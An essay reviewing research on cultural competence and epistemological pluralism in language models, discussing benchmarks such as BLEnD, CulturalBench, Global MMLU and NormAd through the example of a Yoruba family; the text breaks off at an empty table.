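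It also matters who is writing. A tourist's remark about Yoruba weddings and a Yoruba bride's complaint about the price of *aso ebi* are both talk about culture, but the bride is reporting her own experience. The argument also covers only datasets built from explicit commentary, but pretraining text also includes invitations, recipes and family quarrels, in which people follow customs without explaining them.

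Beliefs about a group can be useful knowledge too, as Zhou and colleagues accept. If Tolu thinks her relatives expect 400 guests, she may invite 400 even if most of her relatives would prefer a smaller wedding.

A narrower version of the argument holds despite these objections. People seldom write about what they take for granted, so mined datasets will tend to miss ordinary habits and overrepresent whatever strikes someone as odd. Comments can also persist after the facts behind them change. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Pittsburgh, whose residents are still known for being unpretentious, a reputation that dates from the city's industrial working class, although many now work in health care or universities. Some styles also have no fixed meaning for a dataset to record. Asian American students in one study used a "foreign" accent both to accommodate immigrant parents and to mock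 classmates. Dataset builders should therefore report who wrote the source text and check the claims against other evidence. The same applies to CultureScope's reference answers, which also came from the web.

### Cultural assumptions in ordinary tests

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier criticism of cultural tests to tests that appear to have nothing to do with culture. It calls for "intentionally cultural evaluation", in which researchers examine every choice in a test for cultural assumptions: what to test, how to score it, in what setting, and who decides.

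Their clearest evidence concerns MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions that developers treat as a measure of general ability. They cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that 28% of it requires culturally sensitive knowledge and that accounting for this can change how models rank. Culture also affects tasks that seem neutral, such as writing an email. A Korean employee writing to a superior often begins with the season or the weather, which a marker who values directness might treat as padding.

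Scoring raises similar difficulties. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high marks. A rater in Tokyo who gives a 3 may therefore be as satisfied as one in Chicago who gives a 4. If a developer pools such ratings, training will favour the responses that Americans liked.

The setting matters because a correct answer can still be rude, and a test of factual accuracy would miss the rudeness. Korean grammar marks the social relationship between speakers, and one Korean user felt a little offended when ChatGPT, which the user had thought of as an assistant, suddenly replied in informal speech.

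Researchers who work on other languages often have to build an English version of their dataset before others take the problem seriously, but some problems don't carry over to English. For example, working out from a Korean conversation how two people are related is hard because speakers often omit the subject and use terms of address with particular social meanings, both of which are less common in English.

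Oh and colleagues support their argument with examples, not new experiments, and some of the examples are stronger than others. Even if a choice reflects a culture, it may not distort the results. Researchers can't investigate every choice in every test, and the paper gives no rule for deciding which to investigate first. The MMLU analysis suggests starting with assumptions that change which model scores highest or which users get worse answers.

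### What every model leaves out

Birhane (2021), in *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity*, makes a more radical objection to machine-learning systems that sort people and predict their behaviour. The fuller version in her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), starts from the idea that people and societies are complex adaptive systems, which have histories, change through their interactions, and are never finished. A perfect model of such a system would have to be as complex as the system itself. Every usable model therefore omits something, and its builder's purposes and values influence what it omits.

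Birhane then argues that the patterns a machine finds are often old norms and prejudices. Amazon trained a hiring tool on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and abandoned it in 2018 after finding that it discriminated against women. Acting on a prediction can also help make it true. If the police watch a neighbourhood more closely because software predicts crime there, they will record more crime.

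All models simplify, including maps and anthropologists' books, so the claim about compression proves less than it may seem to. Birhane quotes the remark that a portrait, a shop mannequin and a pig can each be a model of a human being, depending on whether the purpose is to remember a friend, buy clothes or study biology. She accepts that societies have stable habits and does not oppose all prediction. A test of culture should therefore be judged by whether it omits something its users need. A list of wedding customs may be enough to check a travel guide, but not to check advice to a bride who is quarrelling with her parents.

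Her point about predictions that change the world applies more directly to chatbots, whose similar answers could make people's lives more alike. Unlike a hiring tool, however, a chatbot does not have to reduce a person to a label or a score. It can describe two interpretations of a situation and what supports each. Researchers can test whether it does this well.

### Testing interpretation through literature

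Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) propose such a test in *From annotation to reasoning*. Hershcovich also led the 2022 study that introduced aboutness. The test would assess "interpretive depth", meaning how well a model explains what an expression means in its context, supports that reading with evidence, considers alternatives and responds to criticism. The researchers plan to begin with Danish literature, because literary scholars are used to disagreeing about a text while recognising that a rival has argued well.

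Their example is Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore". The narrator compares the elderly Madam Bæk's arrival in Copenhagen, after a hard winter journey, to entering the "new Jerusalem" of the Bible, then describes ordinary streets with no gold or precious stones. A closed-form test could check whether a model can identify the source of the phrase, while an interpretive test checks whether it can explain what the phrase does in the story. More than one explanation can be right. A reader could connect the heavenly image to Madam Bæk's failing health and approaching death, or find gentle comedy in the idea of her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects a city.

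Expert readers would judge three things separately: whether the answer contains errors, such as an invented quotation; how well it connects accurate evidence to its interpretation; and how plausible they find that interpretation. A scholar who prefers the comic reading could then give high marks to a good case for the sombre one. Each reader's opinion on plausibility would stay on record instead of being merged into a majority verdict. The scholars would also challenge the model, which should revise weak claims but keep sound ones instead of giving way to every objection.

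This interpretive test comes closer to thick description than any of the tests above, because the model has to explain what an expression means in a particular place. It also treats disagreement differently. The diversity-aware tests that Wu and colleagues describe compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread in a population, whereas here an unusual reading can earn credit if the evidence supports it.

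Hershcovich and colleagues have not yet reported how any model performs, and they say that the reliability of the scholars' judgements still needs testing. A model may repeat published criticism of a famous story, so they recommend using less familiar works as well. They also recognise that literary scholars' conventions can exclude other voices. Literature is also a small part of life, and a model that interprets Blixen with subtlety might still write a tactless letter to Tolu's cousin. No study has yet shown that the two abilities go together.

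### The case for proxies, and a more modest goal

Expert reading is slow and expensive, whereas a benchmark can put the same thousands of questions to dozens of models. Such tests have exposed gaps, including poor results on Spanish culture when the questions were in Spanish. They are better at revealing failure than at establishing success. A model that doesn't know what *aso ebi* is will almost certainly give Tolu a bad budget, but knowing the term doesn't guarantee a good one. Much of the criticism in this section applies to claims of cultural understanding based on high scores, and does little to weaken the evidence from low scores.

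Zhou and colleagues themselves call work with proxies an important step forward, but they recommend that much of it aim for localization, a more modest goal than cultural competence. In the software industry, localization means adapting a product to a particular market, for example by translating its menus and changing its currency. Companies were doing this long before machine translation was good, because they only had to handle the text in their own product.

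Localization requires developers to state what the system is for, whom it serves and how it should behave. These decisions make it easier to choose a proxy. For a health chatbot, differences in medical knowledge may matter more than nationality. The decisions also determine how far the system should adapt. A recipe app can safely suggest local substitutes for an ingredient, but a health chatbot would do better to ask about a patient's beliefs, because guessing them from the patient's background may insult the patient. Developers would still leave some people out, as a website does when it offers "Spanish" without saying which variety, but they would have to make that choice openly.

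A wedding-planning tool for couples in south-western Nigeria would suit this approach well. Its developers could ask local families what a budget must include and test for exactly that. The general chatbot that Tolu uses is a harder case, because it has no single purpose or audience. It also answers her parents, her foreign guests and a user in Ohio. Its developers can localize particular uses, such as budgets or condolence letters, but they cannot list in advance everyone who will ask for advice or everything they will ask about.

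## What is epistemological pluralism, and what would it require of a language model?

A general chatbot also has to answer people who disagree about how to find out what is true. Suppose Tolu's six-year-old nephew has sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder common in Nigeria that causes attacks of severe pain. His doctor has prescribed a drug. His grandmother fears that he is an *àbíkú*, a child who dies young and is then born again to the same mother, so she calls him Durojaiye, which means "stay and enjoy life". The family's pastor recommends prayer. The boy's mother asks a chatbot what is causing the pain and what she should do. A reply that gave only the doctor's view would ignore much of what the family wants to know, but one that gave all three views equal weight could lead to the boy going without his treatment.

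Epistemological pluralism is the view that there is more than one legitimate way of knowing. It goes further than saying that people reason differently or that anyone may be wrong, but not as far as relativism, which holds that one way of knowing can be better than another only by somebody's own standards.

### Values, interpretations and evidence

People use "pluralism" for several kinds of disagreement, and a chatbot should not treat them all alike. Two relatives of a sick boy may have different values. They may accept the same facts about a risky transplant but disagree about whether to attempt it, because one cares most about a cure and the other about avoiding the danger. They may also interpret his illness differently, as a test of faith or as bad luck. Or they may disagree about standards of evidence, meaning what counts as a reason to believe something.

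Only the disagreement about evidence concerns epistemological pluralism in the strict sense. Someone could welcome many values and interpretations and still hold that scientific observation is the only way to learn what the world is like.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* introduces the problem with a seventeenth-century dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine. Galileo argued from his telescope observations that the Earth goes round the Sun, and Bellarmine rejected this by appeal to Scripture. More observations would not have settled the matter, because the two men disagreed about whether observations could outweigh Scripture. The boy's family is in a similar position if the doctor cites a blood test and the grandmother cites a dream.

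### Şentürk's multiplexity

Recep Şentürk (2023) argues in *Multiplexity* that several standards of evidence are legitimate, each in its proper place. "Multiplexity" is his translation of the Arabic *marātib*, meaning levels or ranks. He starts from Muslim scholars such as al-Ghazali (d. 1111), who wrote on logic, theology, law and Sufism, the mystical tradition of Islam. These scholars argued by pure reason in some books, from scripture in others, and from spiritual experience in others. Şentürk argues that these methods form one system, because reality has several levels and each calls for its own way of knowing. He is answering modern readers, who often take the mix of methods for indecision.

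He works this out in layers:

- *Being* comprises the material world, an unseen world of non-material things, and the divine.
- *Knowledge* comes from objective and subjective sources. The senses, reason and revelation are objective, because a person can argue from them in public. Intuition, dreams and spiritual illumination are subjective and belong in private life. If the two conflict, the objective source overrides the subjective one.
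- *Method* is either reasoning, with or without the help of revelation, or purification of the heart through devotion and service.
- *Truth* varies with the level, so that a claim can be absolute at one level and relative at another.

An outlook is uniplex if it recognises only one level of existence and one method. Şentürk's main examples are positivism, which accepts only knowledge from observation and experiment, and idealism, which treats the mind as the basic reality. He is just as critical of relying on scripture alone. He finds the layered view in al-Ghazali, who compared the heart to a room with one door to the senses and another to the world of spirits. He also finds it in the sixteenth-century Ottoman scholar Tashkoprizade, who classified the sciences by the level of existence they study. Astronomers, for example, study the moon as an object, philosophers study it as a concept,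 and students of literature study it as a word in speech and in writing.

On this theory, the boy's blood belongs to the material world, where Şentürk says only rational methods yield knowledge, so the grandmother's dream cannot override a laboratory result. The pastor can still speak about what the suffering means, and his answer does not compete with the doctor's.

The theory is less clear about how its levels interact. Şentürk adds that other kinds of knowledge "aid" the study of nature, and he quotes with approval an account of medieval scientists who argued about astronomy and medicine partly from revealed texts. He does not explain what a doctor should do if a revealed text contradicts a clinical trial of a drug. Revelation also counts as an objective source in the theory, but a Muslim, a Christian and a priest of Ifá, the Yoruba system of divination, would each name a different revelation.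 A chatbot that adopted multiplexity would therefore take a position that some of its users reject, even if it is a generous one.

Şentürk also has a social theory, set out earlier in *Unity in Multiplexity* (2011). An open civilization recognises other civilizations and their right to coexist with it, while a closed one considers itself the only civilization and tries to assimilate the rest. His main example of openness is the Ottoman Empire, where Jewish, Orthodox Christian and Armenian communities applied their own law in civil and personal matters. He concedes that some Ottoman practices look discriminatory by modern human rights standards, so the example supports legal variety better than equality.

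### Injustice to people as knowers

Şentürk asks which sources of knowledge are legitimate. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker asked in 2007 whose knowledge is taken seriously, and distinguished two ways of wronging a person as a knower. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes someone less because of prejudice against their group. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of their experience, or make others understand it, because society lacks a shared concept for it. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, repeats Fricker's example of women in the 1960s who endured sexual harassment at work before there was a name for it.

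A nurse who assumes, because the boy's mother is poor, that she is exaggerating his pain commits a testimonial injustice. The second kind could arise over the boy's name. Someone who has never heard of an *àbíkú* will hear "Durojaiye" as an ordinary name and miss that his grandmother is pleading with him to stay alive.

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, divide each of Fricker's two kinds again to fit systems that produce text and images:

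| Form | What happens | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats claims from its training data that discredit a group | ChatGPT wrote a denial of the abuse of Uyghurs in Chinese camps |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to make discrediting material | Users of the forum 4chan shared ways to get racist propaganda out of an image generator |
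| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model lacks the cultural background to portray an experience | An image generator gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors broad American smiles |
| Hermeneutical access injustice | A model gives some groups worse information than others | GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths from an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language |

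The examples vary in strength. The ChatGPT text comes from a 2023 test in which the company NewsGuard asked for 100 false narratives. GPT-3.5 supplied 80 and GPT-4 all 100, but because the testers requested falsehoods, the result reflects obedience more than prejudice. The example about smiles rests on one blogger's observation. The airstrike example is more troubling, because users asking an ordinary question got different figures depending on their language.

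Prejudice in Fricker's sense belongs to a listener, so it may also seem odd to accuse software of injustice. Kay and colleagues answer that amplified testimonial injustice requires people to trust a machine too much and believe its output over the group it discredits. Their claim is therefore partly about users, and researchers would have to study users to establish how often this happens.

Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, extend the argument to whole languages. They scored 7,613 languages on presence in online text and datasets and on vitality, which combines the number of speakers with how securely a language passes to the next generation. They classed 27% as "Invisible Giants", which have high vitality but almost no digital presence. A model with little text in such a language may lack the terms its speakers use for their own illnesses. The word "Giant"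 is misleading because the category requires only above-median vitality, which a language can reach with far fewer than a million speakers. The figure therefore does not show that 2,000 languages with millions of speakers are missing from the web.

### Decolonial and Indigenous accounts

Other critics think that listing more perspectives does not solve the main problem. The Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar and the Argentine scholar Walter Mignolo have developed the idea of pluriversality, which draws on the Mexican Zapatista movement's call for a world in which many worlds fit. Pluriversal thinkers reject the view that there is one real world, which science describes, and many cultural opinions about it. A river that engineers treat as a water supply may be a living relative to the people beside it, and on the pluriversal view the second description is as much about reality as the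 first. A chatbot that says the boy "has a genetic disorder, which some Yoruba people believe is a spiritual condition" presents the genetic explanation as knowledge and the Yoruba explanation as merely a belief.

Two-eyed seeing is a more practical proposal. Albert Marshall, an elder of the Mi'kmaq in eastern Canada, used the phrase to mean learning to see with the strengths of Indigenous knowledge through one eye and those of Western knowledge through the other, and using both eyes together. In a study of eels, elders might contribute what they know about the animals' movements from generations of fishing, and biologists their counts. Neither group has to translate its knowledge into the other's terms first. Unlike Şentürk, Marshall does not rank sources of knowledge or assign them to levels of being.

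Two-eyed seeing depends on people working together over time, and much of the knowledge they use is not written down. A language model learns only from what someone, often an outsider, has recorded. A user can learn from it that Mi'kmaw fishers know things that biologists do not, but it cannot replace the fishers in the study.

In *Plurification in/of language technology*, Koch and Giunchiglia (2026) argue that cultural alignment requires plural ways of knowing at five layers: the software, the data, the local norms around a system, the economics of who owns and profits from it, and the settings in which people use it. Adding examples of other cultures is not enough. Letting a community decide how developers collect and use its texts changes who has authority over the knowledge, whereas rewriting a reply in a politer style changes only the output.

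One of their own examples, Giunchiglia's Universal Knowledge Core, shows how hard this is. It connects languages through a shared set of concepts instead of through English, and it records where a language has no word for a concept. This removes English from the centre, but someone still has to decide what the shared concepts are, and a pluriversal critic would ask whether *àbíkú* belongs under illness, spirits or persons.

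### Three kinds of pluralistic model

Unlike these theories, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) specifies what a developer should test. It defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or in one reply that combines them. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if it can be verified conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. To test a model, researchers could survey people, group their answers, remove the unreasonable ones and compare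 the rest with the model's reply. If five answers are reasonable and the model gives three of them plus an unreasonable one, its recall is 3/5 and its precision is 3/4.

A *steerable* model answers from a named point of view, which here can be a faith or a philosophy as well as a culture. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts cultural alignment among the popular uses of this approach. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a changed answer is not enough, because a model could respond to "Yoruba Christian" with a stereotype.

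A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does. In symbols, P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in group g who give it. Researchers can only estimate that share from samples, so the target is uncertain.

The definitions suit different uses. Someone using a model to pilot a survey in Nigeria wants distributional pluralism, but that would be dangerous in a clinic. If 20% of a population would refuse the boy's drug, a model that matched the population would advise against the drug in a fifth of its conversations. Overton pluralism suits advice, since a mother needs to see the reasonable options together rather than one drawn at random. The two can conflict, because a rare but reasonable view is fully presented under the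 Overton definition but hardly appears under the distributional one.

Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that the usual training that turns a model into an assistant reduces distributional pluralism. They gave multiple-choice questions about opinions and personality to LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3 models before and after this training. In almost every comparison, the model's answers were further from the human answers after training. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the Jensen–Shannon distance (closely related to the divergence described earlier) between its answers and those of Japanese respondents rose from 0.40 to 0.55. These models date from 2024 or before. Also, a model that picks one option more decisively may still describe several views well when it writes at length.

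Developers have since tried to train models directly for Overton pluralism. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, collected replies from separate models of particular communities and used another model to merge them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes training a single small model to give several perspectives on its own.

Someone also has to combine the opinions of people who disagree about which reply is best. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a jury whose ratings stay separate until an explicit formula combines them. Suppose the doctor, the pastor and the grandmother rate one reply 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher average, 6.3 against 5.7, but if only the lowest rating counts, the second wins, 5 against 1. Changing a parameter in their formula shifts it gradually from one rule to the other, so developers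 have to state how much weight they give to the person the reply serves worst. Some philosophers would object that values such as piety and health have no common scale, in which case no setting of the parameter is right.

### One illness, several questions

The mother's request contains several questions, and a good reply separates them.

| Her question | What should settle it | What the chatbot should offer |
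|---|---|---|
| What causes the pain? | Medical evidence | One answer |
| What will reduce it? | Medical evidence, above all trials | The treatments that work, and how sure doctors are |
| Why did this happen to our child? | The family's own faith and traditions | Several answers, or a question about what she believes |
| How much risk is a cure worth? | The family's values, given the medical facts | Options and their consequences |

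The cause of the pain is known. In the most common form of sickle-cell disease, a child inherits the sickle-cell gene from both parents, and his red blood cells become stiff and block small blood vessels. This explanation is correct by Sorensen and colleagues' definition, and would be even if most of his village rejected it. Developers need to test for correctness first, because the definition of a reasonable answer includes any answer that enough people accept. A developer who skipped that test could include a popular mistake among the reasonable answers.

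Which treatments reduce the attacks is also a question of evidence. The drug hydroxyurea does, and the chatbot should say so plainly. Useful knowledge can come from outside hospitals too. The Nigerian sickle-cell medicine Niprisan began as a traditional healer's herbal recipe, which researchers then tested on patients. A way of knowing can be a good source of ideas about treatment even if a trial is needed to find out whether each one works. The family's reports are also evidence, because nobody else can say when the boy's pain begins or how bad it is.

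No clinical trial can show his mother why this happened to her son and not to another child. A chatbot could describe how Christians, Muslims and followers of Yoruba religion have understood such suffering, without judging which of them is right. It could also explain how a stem-cell transplant might help him and how it might harm him, and let her weigh the two.

The grandmother's claim is the difficult part because it could mean two things. If she means that the boy's spirit is restless and the family must give him reasons to stay, she can hold that belief and also give him the drug. But if she means that the trouble is a spirit and therefore not in his blood, she is making a claim about the cause, and the evidence is against her. It would be condescending for a chatbot to avoid an argument by treating everything she says as symbolic, since she may well mean it literally. To respect her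 as a knower, the chatbot must find out which claim she is making and, if it is the second, disagree openly. A strict pluriversal thinker may find this unacceptable, but leaving the second claim unchallenged puts the boy at risk.

The same separation helps with Tolu's own dilemma. Suppose her parents oppose the marriage because she and her fiancé both carry the sickle-cell gene. Each child would then have a one in four chance of the disease, whatever they believe. It is up to the couple whether that is a reason not to marry or not to have children.

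### Does pluralism lead to relativism?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Boghossian describes relativism about knowledge as three claims. The first is that there are no absolute facts about what a piece of evidence justifies. The second is that saying evidence justifies a belief means only that it does so according to a system one happens to accept. The third is that there are many such systems, none of them more correct than the others. Boghossian calls this third claim "epistemic pluralism", but in this section pluralism means only that more than one way of knowing is legitimate. Some ways may still be better than others at a given task.

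The argument that pushes pluralists towards relativism comes from Galileo's dispute, but its last step does not follow. In this argument, any rule for choosing between the telescope and Scripture will favour one side, so there is no neutral way to choose, and therefore each side was right by its own standards. The philosopher Markus Seidel objects to a similar argument that if no standard is better justified than another, it is hard to see why any of them justifies anything, and the natural conclusion is scepticism instead of relativism.

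Şentürk has a different reply. He distinguishes multiplexity from postmodern "multiplicity", which sets all views side by side. In the outline of a talk, *Diversity Management in the Era of Open Civilization*, he accepts relativism only within a level. This helps when people agree which level a question belongs to. Galileo and Bellarmine did not agree, since Bellarmine thought that Scripture had authority on whether the Earth moves.

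The family has an advantage over them, because the doctor, the pastor and the grandmother all want the boy to have fewer attacks, and they can count the attacks without any of them giving up a faith. Shared aims like this cannot settle every dispute, but they let a chatbot justify trusting trials on questions about treatment without calling the rest of the family irrational.

Fricker's ideas do not support relativism either. Kay and colleagues illustrate testimonial injustice with Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed residents' complaints about foul tap water until researchers found high levels of lead in it. The residents had a grievance partly because they were right about the water. If the officials' account had been equally true by its own standards, the residents would have had much less to complain about.

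### False balance

A model that always lists several views may make a weak one look strong. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that models were poor at expressing certainty. The kind of support also matters. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, "many families believe it does" and "several trials found it does" both describe support, but only the second is a reason to expect the treatment to work.

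Kay and colleagues run into the same problem with their working definition of truth, which covers statements that people can verify through adequate evidence "or a robust consensus between relevant social groups". Evidence and consensus can conflict, and when they conflict over the cause of an illness, the evidence should take precedence. But agreement among Yoruba speakers is most of the evidence there is for what a Yoruba name expresses.

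False agreement is the opposite of false balance and gets less attention. If a chatbot answers the mother only with genetics, it leaves out the meaning of suffering rather than siding with the doctor or the pastor on it, and she may conclude that there is nothing to discuss.

### Civilizations as blocks, and the West as uniplex

Talk of open and closed civilizations risks the essentialism that critics found in Hofstede's scores. Şentürk partly guards against this. He calls all civilizations "sister civilizations", argues that Islamic law is part of the Western legal tradition, and sees a conflict *within* every society between people who care about all humanity and people who care only for their own nation. His history also describes many arguments among Muslims. For example, the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II commissioned the scholar Jami to write a treatise judging between the theologians, the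 philosophers and the Sufis.

Applications of the theory can easily lose this variety. In *WorldView-Bench*, Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2026) turn multiplexity into a score. They sort perspectives into seven groups, including Western, Islamic and African, plus a category for everything else, and describe the list as practical and incomplete. Yoruba families often include both Muslims and Christians, so the boy's relatives could fall under several of these groups at once.

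The label "uniplex" carries a similar risk. Mushtaq and colleagues trace the uniplex worldview to Enlightenment thinking, and Şentürk writes that Western attempts at a layered view of reality never became a major tradition. Yet Geertz's thick description is a Western method for studying meaning. Lockwood bases her framework on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that all understanding starts from a historical position, and Sorensen and colleagues cite a line of Western pluralists that includes Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls. Şentürk's criticism applies much better to positivism, which has followers and opponents in many countries, than to the West.

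A test of pluralism should therefore look at the kinds of reasons an answer gives as well as where its sources come from. A reply to the boy's mother could use several ways of knowing even if its sources, a geneticist, a theologian and a memoir of grief, were all European. A reply that cited doctors from five continents might still not address her question about why it happened to her son.

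## What do models know about life in different cultures?

A chatbot needs to know something about the belief in *àbíkú* to ask a grandmother what she means by the word. Knowledge tests check whether a model has such information. Most cover more ordinary things that everyone in a place knows but few people write down, such as what small children eat as a snack.

### How researchers build a test

Testing what models know about a culture requires people to write questions and supply answers. Researchers must then decide how closely those people have to agree and what counts as a match when a model replies. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this for everyday life in 16 countries and regions, using 13 languages.

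At least two people from each place wrote questions on food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers dropped any question that made sense in only one country. Native speakers translated the remaining 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?"

Five people from each place then answered all 500 questions. Almost all had lived there for more than half their lives, except for the North Koreans, who were hard to find. Each person could give up to three short answers to a question, or say that they did not know or that the question did not apply. Reviewers from each country removed answers that were based on a misunderstanding and merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep". A model's reply counted as correct if it matched any remaining answer, even if only one person had given it.

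The averages below cover 16 models from 2024 and earlier, answering in the local language.

| Place | Language of the questions | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 79.2 |
| Spain | Spanish | 69.1 |
| Iran | Persian | 50.8 |
| North Korea | Korean | 41.9 |
| Northern Nigeria | Hausa | 21.2 |
| Ethiopia | Amharic | 12.2 |

These scores depend on both language ability and cultural knowledge, so a model that reads Amharic badly will fail questions about Ethiopia regardless of its knowledge of the country. The two Koreas give a fairer comparison because both sets of questions were in Korean. GPT-4, the best model in the study, scored almost 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea. Many of its wrong answers about North Korea would have suited South Korea.

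Other mistakes were stereotypes. Reviewers classified 48% of the Ethiopian answers they examined as stereotypes. For West Java, GPT-4 repeatedly answered food questions with *seblak*, a famous local dish.

Asking the same questions everywhere makes countries comparable, but some questions don't suit every place. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, point out that BLEnD asks about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. People from Northern Nigeria also chose "I don't know" more often than people from anywhere else. On average, 1.9 of the five people answering each question chose it, compared with 0.4 in South Korea. BLEnD excluded questions that three or more of the five could not answer, but the low score for Northern Nigeria may still be partly due to unsuitable questions.

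### When members of a culture disagree

In BLEnD, the most popular answer to a question received an average of only 3.2 votes out of 5. Because people disagree, its short-answer test accepts minority answers, so a model can get full marks without showing that they disagree.

For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people to write questions from their own experience. AI tools helped them turn an observation into four answer options and test whether the question was hard. Five people from the relevant region then marked every option they thought correct. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which cut more than 3,000 questions to 1,696, covering 45 countries and regions.

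This rule makes the answers more reliable, but it also favours customs that nearly everyone shares. If 90% of a population would name a custom, the chance that at least four of five randomly chosen members name it is about 92%. At 70%, the chance falls to 53%, so a custom that most people follow can easily be excluded.

Customs of smaller groups are even more likely to be left out. Questions about Wales failed at first because people from elsewhere in the United Kingdom could not answer them, so the researchers had to send those questions to people living in Wales. For most other countries, their recruitment service did not let them choose people by region, so a question about a Yoruba custom would go to five Nigerians who might all come from other ethnic groups.

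### Translated exams

Many tests in other languages started out in English and carry cultural bias as a result. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) describes two ways of dealing with this bias. Developers can label the culturally loaded questions in an existing test, as those of Global MMLU did, or use local exams instead, as those of INCLUDE did.

The existing test in the first case was MMLU, whose exam questions cover 57 subjects. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) recruited 200 people to examine 2,850 of these questions, with at least three people reading each one. They called a question culturally sensitive if at least half of its readers thought that answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English. 792 questions met this definition, which is the 28% mentioned earlier.

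The label "sensitive" can give the wrong impression. Of the sensitive questions that readers linked to one culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.1% African culture. Nearly three-quarters of the Western ones concerned the United States. The Yoruba version of these questions therefore mostly tests what a model knows about the United States.

Singh and colleagues compared how 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked on each type of question with how they ranked on the whole sample. In each language, models changed rank an average of 3.4 times on the neutral questions and 5.7 times on the sensitive ones. They conclude that cultural content distorts rankings. But the neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so the ranking based on them would be closer to the overall one even if culture had no effect. The two types of question also differ in subject matter. More than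 half of the sensitive questions come from the humanities and only 3% from science, technology and mathematics, so a model could rise in the ranking on these questions because it is good at history.

Translation adds its own errors. Singh and colleagues started with Google Translate for 41 languages, and reviewers checked some of the translations and edited 37% of those. The published test still relies on machine translation for 16 languages, so a model may lose marks because a question is badly worded.

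More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries avoided this problem in *Global PIQA* (2025) by writing questions directly in their own languages. The test measures common sense about everyday objects and activities. It has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, and a model chooses between two answers for each. One team read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that the wording sounded natural. About 60% of the questions involve local foods, customs or other things specific to a culture.

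The same project also translated 103 questions with as little cultural content as possible into 131 language varieties. Some closed models averaged over 90% across languages, but on the translated questions even the best closed model scored 68 points lower in its weakest language than in its strongest. Since these questions avoid local customs, the gap is mainly evidence of differences in language ability. A model that is weak in a language would also do badly on questions in that language about its speakers' culture, whatever it had learned about them from English text.

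The locally written questions are better evidence about culture, but a set of 100 questions is small. If a model scores 90% in one language, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so a difference of 3 or 4 points between two models could easily be due to chance.

### Knowing a custom and applying it

Users are more likely to describe a situation than to ask for a fact, so *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could judge behaviour in 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The stories do not mention a country. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them from customs described in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with members of each community.

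In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model must say whether this is acceptable, with "yes", "no" and "neutral" as the possible answers. It gets one of three hints:

| Hint | In Michael's case | Best models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Egypt | 51–56 | not tested |
| Country and a general value | Egypt; appreciation of the host's effort | 59–63 | 91.6 |
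| The rule itself | Leave a little food to show abundance and appreciation | 82–88 | 95.6 |

The correct answer is "no". The jump in the last row suggests that models often failed because they did not know or did not recall the custom. Even when given the rule, they made more mistakes than people did. GPT-4 scored the 88%, but it may have had an advantage because a version of it wrote the stories. The next-best model, Mistral-7B, scored 82%.

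The comparison with people is rough. Two graduate students from India supplied the scores for the last row. For the middle row, students from India, China and South Korea each judged only 12 stories about their own country, and few people would do as well across all 75 countries.

Some of the models' errors are also debatable. When given the rule, the best models gave the expected answer for only 42% of the neutral stories, compared with 98% for people. In one neutral story from Mexico, Alex shares lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly, and the rule given is about complimenting the food. "Neutral" is right if the question is whether Alex followed that rule, but most people would call sharing lunch acceptable.

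The stronger models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from the group that Rao and colleagues call African-Islamic. This test, too, covers only each country's dominant customs. If an Egyptian family likes its guests to finish their food, the test still marks a model wrong for advising a guest to do so.

### One question in four formats

One person who wrote questions for CulturalBench noted that Singaporeans reserve seats with a packet of tissues. The first two rows of the table show how CulturalBench uses this fact. The other two rows are hypothetical versions in the style of other tests.

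| Format | The task | How to earn the mark |
|---|---|---|
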